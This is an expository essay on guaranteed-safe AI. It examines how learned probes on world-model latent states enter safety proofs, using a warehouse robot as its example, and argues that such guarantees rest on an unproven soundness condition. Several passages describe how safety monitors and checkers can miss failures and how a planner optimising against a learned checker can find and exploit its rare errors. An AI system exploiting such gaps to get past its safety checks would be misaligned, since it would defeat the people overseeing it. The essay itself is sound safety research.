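# Learned concept probes in guaranteed-safety arguments

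## World models, latent states and probes in guaranteed-safety arguments

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, comparable to the certification regulators require for aircraft and nuclear power plants. The guarantee holds relative to a mathematical model of the world. In some versions, that model is a neural network trained on sensor data, which represents each situation as a list of numbers with no assigned meanings. Developers therefore train a much smaller second model, called a probe, to tell from the numbers whether a human concept applies, such as whether a person is present. A proof that uses the probe contains a term defined only by a trained classifier, and it is an open question how much such a proof establishes about the physical world.

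### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" and defined it. Its scheme has three components besides the AI system. A world model describes how the system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a guarantee that others can audit.

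An appendix gives the formal version. A policy π turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next (a set, because the modeller may not know the odds). The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. Because ψ takes only the policy and the model as inputs, the physical world affects the result only as far as m represents it. Under the definition, the model should therefore also cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possibilities.

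A warehouse robot makes a convenient example. It carries parcels between shelves, and it must not enter an aisle where a person stands. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, uses a close relative, a delivery agent that has to avoid workers and other robots while a verifier checks its learned world model. For the robot here, the specification is one line:

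G [ robot enters the aisle ⇒ no person is in the aisle ]

The G comes from temporal logic and means "at all times". The clause on the right, "no person is in the aisle", is the safety predicate, a statement about the physical situation that is either true or false.

Definition 3.1 of the framework allows several kinds of guarantee for such a line. The verifier may prove that no course of events in the world model violates it, or establish an upper bound on the probability of a violation, say one in a million per shift. If the verifier can do neither, the definition also allows an estimate of such a bound that converges to the right value as computing time grows. This last kind is much weaker in practice, since a verifier that stops after a finite time may still be far off. Dalrymple and colleagues require more than convergence alone for strong guarantees on their eleven-step scale of verifiers.

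All of these are relative to the model, and the paper shows how model error weakens them in a simple case. If the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error probability of 1 in 10,000 per step and a run of 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

### The perception specification gap

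Half of the robot's specification is easy to make precise. The robot tracks its position on a floor plan, so "robot enters the aisle" can be written as a few inequalities between coordinates. Checking the other half requires a camera.

Suppose the camera delivers colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each image is a list of 49,152 whole numbers between 0 and 255, and a formula over pixels has to pick out the lists that show a person in the aisle. Since the staff wear orange vests, a first attempt might count a person as present if the part of the image showing the aisle floor contains a connected patch of at least 150 pixels with a red value above 200 and a blue value below 80. This formula is precise, but it mistakes a traffic cone or a pallet in orange wrap for a person, and it misses a visitor without a vest or a worker crouching behind a box with one arm showing. Each added clause for skin,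 outlines or shadows has its own exceptions, such as a poster with a face on it or a reflection in a polished floor. Listing the images one by one is hopeless, because the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits.

The perception specification gap is the lack of a formal definition, over raw sensor data, of the concepts that a safety specification mentions. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) asks what the specification would be for a car's module that tells humans from other objects. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) says more generally that when a network performs a task that mimics human perception, a formal specification of the task is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a study of the car industry's safety standard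 ISO 26262, attributes the difficulty to vocabulary. Sentences in first-order logic are built from constants, predicates and functions, and an array of pixels supplies none that correspond to a pedestrian. The paper calls this the grounding problem.

Much of the work on verifying neural networks has avoided formally defining the concepts the networks are meant to recognise. For example, a classifier is locally robust if small changes to the pixels don't change its answer, and researchers can state and check this property without defining what a person looks like. But a robust classifier can still be wrong. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) argues that formal analysis of deep perception networks has difficulty producing useful results as long as nobody can characterise the relevant set of input images.

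Seshia and his co-authors had a way out, which was to change the problem. Their example is an automatic emergency brake. Nobody needs to specify what the car's object detector should do with each image, they argue, because the requirement on the whole car is easy to write:

G [ vehicle moving ⇒ dist(x_vehicle, x_object) > Δ ]

The specification requires that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance from any object exceeds a safe minimum Δ. This formula doesn't mention pixels or a neural network. It is a serious reply, and Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Sanjit Seshia, repeat it with approval. However, it depends on a model that has a variable, x_object, for the position of each object. An engineer who writes a traffic simulator by hand includes that variable, so the formula can refer to it.

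A simulator can extend the same idea to images. Seshia and colleagues describe a space of "semantic features", such as which cars and cyclists are present and where, and a rendering procedure R that turns a scene s into an image x = R(s). *CAMUS* (2019) specifies perception systems this way, using properties that involve the simulator and its parameters as well as the network. In a simulated warehouse, "a person is in the aisle" would be a condition on the scene's parameters, and R would generate the pixels from them. The real warehouse has no such list of parameters, and a world model trained on its camera images does not come with one.

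### What a learned world model contains

A learned world model of the kind at issue has two parts. The encoder E turns an observation o, such as a camera image, into a latent state z, which is a vector of numbers. The latent dynamics f predict the next latent state from the current one and an action:

z = E(o),  z′ = f(z, a)

A planner or verifier can apply f repeatedly to predict the consequences of a sequence of actions without producing images. Many systems add memory or randomness, but the two equations are enough for most purposes.

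*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact world model with about 15 million parameters and a latent state of 192 numbers. The model learns from recorded images and actions, without labels or rewards. One term of the training loss is the squared distance between the predicted next latent state and the one the encoder computes from the actual next image. With this term alone, the encoder could map every image to the same vector, which would make every prediction correct but the model useless. To prevent this, a second term pushes the latent states toward a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

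Neither term refers to people, aisles or anything else in the scene, and this is why the coordinates of z carry no stated meaning. A short calculation makes the point sharper. Take a trained model and rotate all its latent states by a fixed rotation Q, so that the new encoder is QE(o) and the new dynamics are Qf(Qᵀz, a), where Qᵀ undoes the rotation. The prediction error becomes

‖Qf(E(o), a) − QE(o′)‖ = ‖f(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖,

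because rotations preserve distances. The cloud looks the same from every direction, so the second term gives no reason to prefer one version over the other. If the first coordinate happened to track a person's distance from the aisle and the second the brightness of the lamps, a turn of 45 degrees would replace them with a scaled sum and a scaled difference of the two, and training could as well have ended there.

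Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that one training recipe of this family recovers the true variables of the world up to a rotation or reflection, provided that those variables are independent, follow a bell curve and change linearly with added noise. This is a strong result, but it concerns an idealised world, and even there no single coordinate need correspond to a single variable. They also show that, within the broader class of worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only for the bell curve. *DSReg* (2026) starts from this limitation and proposes a training method meant to recover the individual variables.

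A latent state may also lack the information, or hold it in a form that is hard to extract. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained world models on a simulated robot finger pushing objects that looked alike but differed in mass, drag and stiffness. They then tried to read these properties from the latent states with linear probes, scoring the probes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. On stiffness, the probe scored −0.01 for a model that received touch readings as input but was not trained to predict them, and 0.43 for a model that received only images but was trained to predict touch. The prediction target mattered more than the input. Similarly, a warehouse model could predict its own next latent states quite well and still keep little trace of a person who takes up twenty pixels at the far end of the aisle.

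### Probes

The numbers in a latent state have no labels, so people have to supply their meaning. For the warehouse robot, the developers would first train the world model and freeze its parameters. People then label several thousand recorded camera images "person in aisle" or "aisle clear", and the frozen encoder converts each image into its latent state z. The developers use these pairs of latent states and labels to fit a function s(z) that is high when the aisle is clear and low when someone is in it. The simplest choice is linear, s(z) = w·z + b, which has 193 parameters for a latent state of 192 numbers. Finally, they pick a threshold τ, and the probe classifies a latent state as safe when s(z) ≥ τ. With a higher threshold, the probe misclassifies fewer occupied aisles as clear, but the robot stops in front of more empty ones. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing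 the threshold.

A small nonlinear network can replace the linear function, and the difference is sometimes large. Maes and colleagues tested both on a task in which an agent pushes a block across a plane. The linear probe's estimates of the block's angle had a correlation of 0.902 with the true angle, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.990 from the same latent states. (These probes return a quantity, where the warehouse probe returns a yes or no.)

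Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier on safety labels to help robots avoid failures that are easy to recognise in an image but very hard to specify, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. The classifier gives each latent state a score, and a negative score means failure. In training, a safe example adds to the loss whenever its score falls below a small positive margin δ, and a failure adds to the loss whenever its score rises above −δ. Without the margin, the classifier could minimise the loss by scoring everything zero. The trained classifier defines the failure set for a latent safety filter, which checks proposed actions in latent space. Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfect solution would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model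 and the classifier, that is, in the robot's "representation of the world".

They trained this classifier in two ways, which affects what it can detect. In their hardware experiments, they trained it after the world model, as in the warehouse procedure above. The labels then have no influence on the encoder, so if the encoder maps an occupied aisle and an empty one to the same z, the classifier cannot distinguish them, however many labels are added. In their simulated driving task, they trained the classifier together with the world model. The safety loss then also adjusts the encoder, favouring latent states that preserve whatever the labels depend on, and the planner uses these states.

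*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) adds a third arrangement from the literature, in which developers leave the world model unchanged and train a separate encoder on the safety labels. This encoder reads the camera image directly, so it can keep details that the world model's encoder dropped, but it can't recover details missing from the image itself.

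In all of these designs, the concept is learned from labelled examples. The idea predates its use in world models. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposed "specification networks". For example, to verify how a driving network behaves at stop signs, one trains a second network to recognise stop signs and writes the formal property in terms of the second network's output. The paper treats the availability of adequate specification networks as essential, and suggests that regulators might one day provide them as references. Dalrymple and colleagues also include learned concepts, at level 4 of a 0-to-7 scale for specifications. A specification at that level is written in logic at the top and uses "uninterpreted" neural components to connect human concepts to physical states.

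For the warehouse robot, with a probe trained on the frozen world model, the specification that reaches the verifier is

G [ robot enters the aisle ⇒ s(z) ≥ τ ].

Every symbol in this line has an exact definition, and a verifier can compute with all of them. The line no longer refers to the person in the aisle, except through the labels the developers used to fit s.

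## Where the probe enters the proof

A verifier can prove G [ robot enters the aisle ⇒ s(z) ≥ τ ] without establishing anything about people. Suppose the probe returns s(z) = 1 for every latent state and the threshold is τ = 0.5. Then s(z) ≥ τ always holds, so the verifier can prove the specification for any policy, including one that drives the robot into someone.

A properly trained probe is far better than this one, but what makes it better lies outside the theorem. The argument about probes in safety proofs starts from this point. It has four premises:

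1. The theorem shows only that, in the world model, the robot enters the aisle in latent states that the probe labels safe.
2. The conclusion that no person is in the aisle also needs the soundness condition: in every reachable physical situation that the probe labels safe, the aisle is in fact empty.
3. Developers fit the probe to samples, so their evidence for the soundness condition is statistical and tied to the distribution the samples came from.
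4. A proof of the condition would need a formal definition of "a person is in the aisle" over the encoder's inputs, and the lack of that definition was the reason for training a probe.

The guarantee depends on a premise about the probe that is no better established than the perception the guarantee was meant to replace. Together, the encoder E and the probe s turn a camera image o into a score, s(E(o)), so with a threshold they form a two-stage person detector. The developers could have put an ordinary detector in the specification instead, proved that the robot enters only when the detector reports an empty aisle, and faced the same question about that detector. The world model does let the robot look ahead by applying the probe to predicted latent states, but the probe then reads vectors that no camera image produced.

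### The soundness condition

Let x be a physical situation in the warehouse, h(x) the image the camera records in it, and R the set of situations that can arise while the robot operates. P(x) is true when no person is in the aisle. The soundness condition is

for every x in R: s(E(h(x))) ≥ τ ⇒ P(x).

The condition forbids the probe from accepting an occupied aisle but allows it to refuse any number of empty ones. A probe that never accepts satisfies the condition, but the robot then never delivers a parcel. Soundness therefore requires a miss rate of zero over R, while the robot's usefulness depends on the refusal rate. The condition is especially strict where something blocks the camera's view. If a pallet completely hides a crouching worker, the image is the same as it would be if the worker weren't there, so a sound probe has to refuse in both cases.

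High accuracy differs from this condition, partly because accuracy counts both kinds of error together. Suppose 200 of 10,000 held-out images show an occupied aisle. A probe that accepts 30 of those 200 and makes no other mistake is 99.7 per cent accurate but has a miss rate of 15 per cent. A probe that catches all 200 but refuses 1,000 empty aisles is only 90 per cent accurate but has a miss rate of zero. Accuracy is also an average over one sample, whereas the condition covers every situation in R, including those too rare to appear in any sample, so a single photograph of an occupied aisle that the probe accepts refutes the condition.

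### Why the evidence stays statistical

Developers can test the probe on held-out labeled images. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize companies' current practice of evaluating AI models mainly by trying them out. They argue that any empirical evaluation needs strong assumptions, for instance that the test inputs are sufficiently similar to those in deployment. If a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but human drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Similarly, warehouse workers who learn that the robot always stops may begin to cut across its path or kneel in front of it to pick something up, and the test set contains few such images. Dalrymple and colleagues advise readers to assume that the distribution of inputs will shift, since powerful AI itself creates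 new situations.

Dalrymple and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer guarantees based on a model. That is a good reason when the model's terms are defined, but when one of them is a trained probe, the objection to testing applies to that term and therefore to the guarantee.

A direct proof of the soundness condition would avoid sampling. P(x) is simple to write down. If x includes everyone's position, "no person is in the aisle" reduces to a few inequalities on the floor plan. The obstacle is h, the process by which people, vests, lamps and a lens produce an image. Without a mathematical description of h, a proof needs a definition of which images show a person, and the developers don't have one. If they did, they could write it into the specification and drop the probe, or at least check the probe against it. An intermediate option is to assume a simplified description of h, such as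 a renderer, or a bound on perception errors (a "perception contract"), and prove the condition relative to that. The proof then depends on how well the assumed description or bound fits the real camera.

### The chain for the warehouse robot

Suppose the robot is waiting at the entrance to an aisle. The encoder turns the current image into z, the policy proposes driving in, and the dynamics model predicts the next latent state z′. The probe gives z′ a score of 1.3, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the robot enters.

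| Link in the chain | Status |
|---|---|
| The latent state z is the encoder's output for the camera image | Definition |
| A latent state counts as safe when its score is at least τ | Definition |
| In the world model, the robot enters the aisle only in states that count as safe | Theorem |
| The predicted latent state is close to the one the encoder will compute after the move | Empirical assumption |
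| Wherever the encoder's latent state counts as safe, the aisle is empty | Empirical assumption (the soundness condition) |
| The aisle is empty when the robot enters | Follows from the links above |

"Close" in the fourth row has an exact meaning if the probe is linear. Since s(z) = w·z + b, an error of size e in the latent state changes the score by at most ‖w‖e. The developers can therefore prove the stricter requirement s(z′) ≥ τ + ‖w‖e in the model, and then the only assumption they need about the dynamics is that the error stays below e. A larger margin can't secure the soundness condition in the same way, because it helps only if occupied aisles score lower.

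The table is an instance of a general pattern. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe it for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control:

abstract guarantee ∧ assumption ⇒ operational guarantee

An abstract guarantee concerns the model and the material used in the design, such as training data and networks, while an operational guarantee concerns the real machine in its surroundings. If the assumption fails, the abstract guarantee remains true but no longer supports any conclusion about the machine.

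### Latent safety filters

The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues has the same structure and runs on a real robot arm. Their classifier ℓ defines a failure set in latent space, {z : ℓ(z) < 0}. A state outside this set can still be hopeless. Once the arm has yanked up the closed end of an open bag of sweets, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, although none may have left the bag yet. To find such states, the filter uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for working out where a system can still avoid failure. It assigns each latent state a value

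V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] },

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a, and E[ ] here stands for an average over the model's randomness. The maximum picks the best available action, and the minimum keeps the worst classifier score. If the model has no randomness, V(z) is the lowest score the robot will meet from z onwards when it acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that no sequence of actions avoids failure. In one simulated run, in which the arm knocked over two blocks, the classifier reported failure only in the last frame, at step 28, while V had already turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

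Nakamura and colleagues compute V "in imagination", using the world model's predictions without further trials on the robot. In their simulated driving task, the latent state has 544 numbers, too many for an exact solution, so they approximate V with reinforcement learning. Each imagined run in that task starts from a recorded observation and lasts at most 25 steps, which keeps the predicted states from drifting too far from the data. The same computation yields a backup policy, which always chooses the action with the highest predicted value. In operation, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action, allows the action if the value exceeds a small threshold, and otherwise switches to the backup policy. The threshold can be zero in theory, but they set it to 0.3 on the arm.

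Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs of the arm and labelled the spills by hand. A policy trained on deliberately bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked for bags of the same sweets in new colours, but failed to prevent spills with another brand, whose bags were stiffer. They suspect that the dynamics model did not generalise to the stiffer bags, which would make this a failure of the fourth link in the table.

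The classifier's misses also affect earlier states, because V gets information about failure only from ℓ. If ℓ gives some kind of spill a positive score, there is no negative value to pass back, so every state that leads only to that kind of spill also looks safe and V gives no early warning. Solving for V exactly would not help, because the solution would be for the wrong failure set. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances, because errors can enter through the world model, the classifier and the learned value function.

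Their driving task also shows why the direction of an error matters. A simulated car has to avoid a round obstacle, and because the obstacle has a formula, the team could compute which states were truly safe. They tested the latent filter against one that received the car's true coordinates. The filter with true coordinates had a slightly higher F1 score, which treats both kinds of error alike, at 0.987 to 0.984. But it accepted about 5 per cent of the unsafe states, while the latent filter accepted about 1.4 per cent. The latent filter was therefore closer to being sound, though neither was sound. Nobody can make this comparison for spilled sweets or for people in aisles, because the set of truly safe states has no formula there.

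### World model, specification or verifier

A probe could belong to any of the framework's three components, and the choice affects where its errors appear.

Dalrymple and colleagues' scale places learned concepts in the specification. The verifier therefore treats the probe as correct by definition, and verification cannot reveal a misclassified image. Under the framework, specifications should also express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. A works council can debate the sentence "no person is in the aisle", but it would have to inspect the labelled images to judge a linear probe, since it can hardly debate the probe's 193 parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for a complex concept may match human judgement in normal situations but diverge from it when a system optimises against the proxy. A specification may therefore need to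 be highly accurate when the system it constrains is good at planning.

If the probe belongs to the world model, its output is an estimate of a physical fact. The model should cover every relevant possibility, so it has to allow for the aisle being occupied even when the probe's score for "empty" is high. It could bound the probability of this error at each entry by some ε, which someone has to supply. The error compounds over repeated entries like any other model error, so a worse probe gives a visibly weaker guarantee.

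A probe could also count as part of the verifier, as a check on the system's behaviour, but it would rank low. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want at least a verifier that can quantify its coverage of the state space after a finite time, and preferably one that gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. A good result on a standard test set reaches only level 2 on their scale from 0 to 10. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does classify latent safety filters as verifiers, but it uses the word for anything that scores a robot's behaviour. It surveys about 150 such mechanisms and places these filters among those whose score comes from the robot's own model. Such scores are easy to obtain, and they reflect the model more directly than the task.

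Treating the probe as part of the world model is the most informative choice, because the final number then reflects the probe's error. If the probe is part of the specification instead, the theorem can be the same whether the probe is good or bad.

### The objection from ordinary engineering

An engineer may not find this alarming, because every proof about a physical machine rests on measurements. People trust bridges even though the strength of the steel is an empirical premise. David Manheim makes this case for autonomous cars in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024). He writes that nobody would try to verify Newtonian physics, and that the proof shows the car will not crash in a given situation if Newtonian physics is correct. Sensors can also enter the proof as assumptions, with measured failure rates, built-in error detection and redundancy. Manheim adds verified software and Responsibility-Sensitive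 Safety, a formal set of driving rules that defines what a car must do to avoid causing accidents. He argues that the resulting system has "provably bounded risk". Dalrymple and colleagues similarly reply to their critics that any strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Their framework also accepts bounds on probability, so it never required certainty about perception.

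This strong objection defeats the claim that a guarantee with a probe in it is worthless, but not the conclusion that the guarantee is conditional. A probe and a distance sensor play the same logical role, since each contributes a premise that links a number to a physical fact. Any difference in kind must lie in the evidence for those premises.

The maker of a laser rangefinder can state that its error stays below 2 centimetres at distances up to 30 metres and temperatures between −10 and 50 degrees. A thermometer shows whether the robot is still within the temperature range. The corresponding condition for a probe is that the situation resembles those in the training images, and telling whether a new situation does is another perception problem.

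Redundancy also works less well with probes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, then both fail together with probability at most 1/n². Two independent rangefinders that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million. But a probe is a fixed function, so it gives the same wrong answer to the same image in every robot that carries a copy. Two different probes on the same latent state z also both lack whatever the encoder lost, so a second probe can't detect a person if z contains no information about them.

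The probe's error rate must also be very low. Suppose the robot approaches 200 aisles per shift and finds a person in 2 per cent of them, or four. To keep the expected number of violations below one per million shifts, the probe may miss at most one occupied aisle in 4 million. Even if it made no mistakes in testing, the developers would need to test it on about 12 million independent images of occupied aisles to support that rate with 95 per cent confidence, and the result would hold only for aisles like those in the images.

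Finally, a planner searches among actions for one that the probe accepts. Wan and colleagues argue that average accuracy is enough for a checker that sorts a fixed set of recordings, but that a checker that decides during operation whether a robot may act must have "no exploitable region", because a search can find a rare error and return to it. None of the agreement rates they collected came from behaviour selected by searching against the checker. They also report that one learned checker's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded video and video generated by a world model. This is directly relevant to probes that developers train on encoded images and then apply to predicted states.

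Most of these differences are of degree. The rangefinder also has odd failures, such as with mirrors and glass doors, and control software can exploit a sensor's errors too. The closest thing to a difference in kind is that only the rangefinder's limits have been described in measurable terms. But every neural network that detects pedestrians has the same problem as the probe, so the probe should be compared with perception software rather than with a rangefinder. Manheim calls estimating engineering reliability a solved problem, adversarial attacks aside, yet he also describes neural networks as poorly understood and prone to failures that are hard to characterise. He suggests that simple, verified code could restrict what the network may do. In the warehouse, that code would depend on the probe to determine whether the aisle is clear.

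### Safety in an open world

Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, argued in the comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* that safety engineering handles known hazards well and has traditionally worked with the failure probabilities of components. He considers perception harder because the system must measure its own uncertainty. Dietterich considers this problem solved for situations that resemble the training data. For new kinds of situation, the system needs an internal representation that separates the unfamiliar from the familiar, and he believes that nobody can guarantee one. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need a perfect measure of the system's ignorance.

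Manheim agreed with this as a general claim but denied that it undermines narrow goals, such as a car that doesn't cause accidents. By analogy, code that is provably free of known technical flaws is worth having even though it can't stop a con artist from tricking an employee into revealing a password. The analogy suits the parts of the car whose inputs have definitions, but it fits the warehouse less well because recognising a person is part of the narrow goal.

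Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, quoted Dietterich's sentence and answered it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that perfect knowledge is unnecessary if the model errs on the safe side. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without giving the exact temperature. The specification can also be cautious and just define which states the system may enter. A monitor can compare predictions with observations during operation and switch to a simpler controller when they diverge.

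Ammann is right that a proof only needs to err on the safe side, which weakens Dietterich's argument as he stated it. But a probe errs on the safe side only if every aisle it accepts as empty is in fact empty, which is the soundness condition. Raising the threshold makes the probe more cautious but doesn't show that it is cautious enough. The monitor can also miss an occupied aisle. If the encoder maps that aisle to the latent state of an empty one, the prediction and the observation agree, so the monitor raises no alarm. Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields with solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

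One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was much harsher, calling it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible, and adding that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. The second remark goes too far, because when a guarantee is conditional, a monitor can check whether its conditions hold.

Dietterich proposed renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", stating the assumptions openly and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce them. Manheim liked the idea and changed his essay's title to match. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) later presented safety in open worlds as a matter of control, in which operators look for anomalies, near misses and departures from the intended conditions and never regard the design as finished.

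Researchers seldom state their assumptions about perception so openly. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common guarantee, but only 8.5 per cent of the labels they assigned to assumptions concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8 per cent for modelling. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare and typically described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change. These shares may understate the attention researchers give to perception. Li and colleagues warn that their broad modelling category may include some perception assumptions and that researchers may omit others for lack of space. They recommend that researchers state the conditions on perception behind each guarantee, such as a minimum detection rate for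 objects that matter to safety, and report how the result changes when those conditions tighten or loosen. For the warehouse robot, that would mean printing the assumed miss rate beside the theorem, along with the lighting, distances and clothing for which the developers measured it.

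## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

Developers seldom know the miss rate that should accompany the theorem. They usually have a score on held-out images, such as 97 per cent accuracy or, for a probe that estimates a quantity, an R² of 0.9 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). People take a good score as support for several claims, only some of which are relevant to whether the robot will drive into an occupied aisle.

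### Four claims behind one score

| Claim | Meaning for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Presence | The latent state contains information about whether a person is in the aisle |
| Decodability | A probe of the chosen type, such as a linear one, can extract that information |
| Form | The encoder represents the person in the way the probe reads it, for example as one of the main directions in latent space |
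| Use | The dynamics model relies on that information when it predicts the next latent state |

High probe accuracy is good evidence that a network's activations contain information about the concept and that the probe can decode it, at least on images like those in the test. It is weak evidence about how the network represents the concept or whether the network uses that information.

Information can also be present when a probe fails to detect it. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to divide whole numbers modulo 97. Its nonlinear output stage reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same internal states reached about 20 per cent. In some other training runs, the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded in those runs, but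 in no others.

The wording of a concept can affect a probe's accuracy as much as the type of probe does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes scored 62 to 75 per cent at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99 per cent at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Either label can be worked out from the other and whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't do this conversion. A warehouse probe for "person in the aisle" might likewise do worse than one for "person ahead of the robot".

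The soundness condition needs none of the four claims, because a probe that refuses every aisle is sound even if the latent state contains no information. To be useful, the probe must also accept some empty aisles. This requires that some latent states occur only when the aisle is empty, and that the probe can separate them from the rest. A useful sound probe therefore needs a limited kind of presence and decodability, but the concept doesn't have to be a main direction in latent space, and the dynamics model doesn't have to rely on it.

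None of the four claims is enough, either. A badly fitted probe could accept occupied aisles even if the encoder gave every physical situation its own latent state. Developers measure decodability by an average score, which can't establish soundness. Even if the encoder devotes a main direction to people, the developers may set the threshold wrongly, or the direction may respond to standing people but not crouching ones. A dynamics model could track people perfectly while the probe reads some other feature that accompanied people in the training images. All four claims are also about the labels, which record what the labellers believed they saw.

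### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Whether the dynamics model uses the information the probe reads does matter for another assumption in the argument, that the predicted latent state is close to the one the encoder will compute after the move. If the dynamics model ignores a worker walking towards the aisle, it may predict an empty aisle, and even a perfect probe will then report that the aisle is empty.

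Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show that even perfect probe accuracy does not guarantee good control. They tested this on CartPole, a task in which a controller moves a cart to swing up a hinged pole and balance it. They used the true physical state as the latent state and the true simulator as the dynamics, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. The controller's performance fell, but the probes kept an R² of 1 throughout because the noise did not affect the states they were reading.

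They found a milder version of this in trained models. They measured the dynamics by having a model predict several steps ahead and comparing the result with the latent state the encoder computed from the actual later images. For TD-MPC2, a world model that learns from rewards, agreement on CartPole after ten steps was 97.4 per cent when the model received the simulator's coordinates and 29.6 per cent when it received images. Yet across their models and tasks, probes mostly recovered positions with errors between 0 and 7 per cent of a chance baseline, with little difference between coordinates and images. A safety engineer who looked only at the position probe would have missed the poor predictions.

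Models with similar probe accuracy can also differ widely in how well they support planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2026) compared four variants of LeWorldModel on a block-pushing task. Their linear-probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in R², but their success rates ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent. The planner chose actions by the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's latent state. Two encoders can hold the same information but place the same situations at quite different distances from each other, and a probe score does not measure those distances.

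Researchers therefore intervene on a model's hidden states to test whether the model uses the information a probe recovers from them. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, reports evidence in favour of probes from IRIS, a world model trained on the video game Breakout. A linear probe recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85, compared with −1.21 for an untrained model. When Zhang pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction, the model's predictions changed, and larger pushes produced larger changes (correlations of at least 0.96). However, a larger push in almost any direction would disturb the predictions more, so a comparison with random directions would make this evidence much more convincing.

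Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter test. Their model predicts collisions between two discs and has a hidden state of 192 numbers. They edited this state once, to represent a change in one disc's velocity, and let the model run for twelve steps without further help. To pass, the model had to match the future the simulator gave for the changed velocity without altering unaffected quantities. Edits confined to four directions passed the test for velocities, but edits to positions failed the controls. Liu and Chen derived the four directions from the differences between hidden states with and without the change, rather than from a probe. Probe directions may be a poor guide to which edits will change a model's behaviour. In a language model, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the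 features that best matched a true-or-false probe with features chosen partly by how they activate. Removing the second group changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe with enough capacity can score well by learning most of the task itself. Researchers in language processing ran into this problem first. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a "control task" by randomly assigning one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can reproduce them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

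A small neural network probe scored 97.3 per cent on real parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe, although they were almost equally accurate on the real task. Dropout, the usual method for regularizing such networks, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

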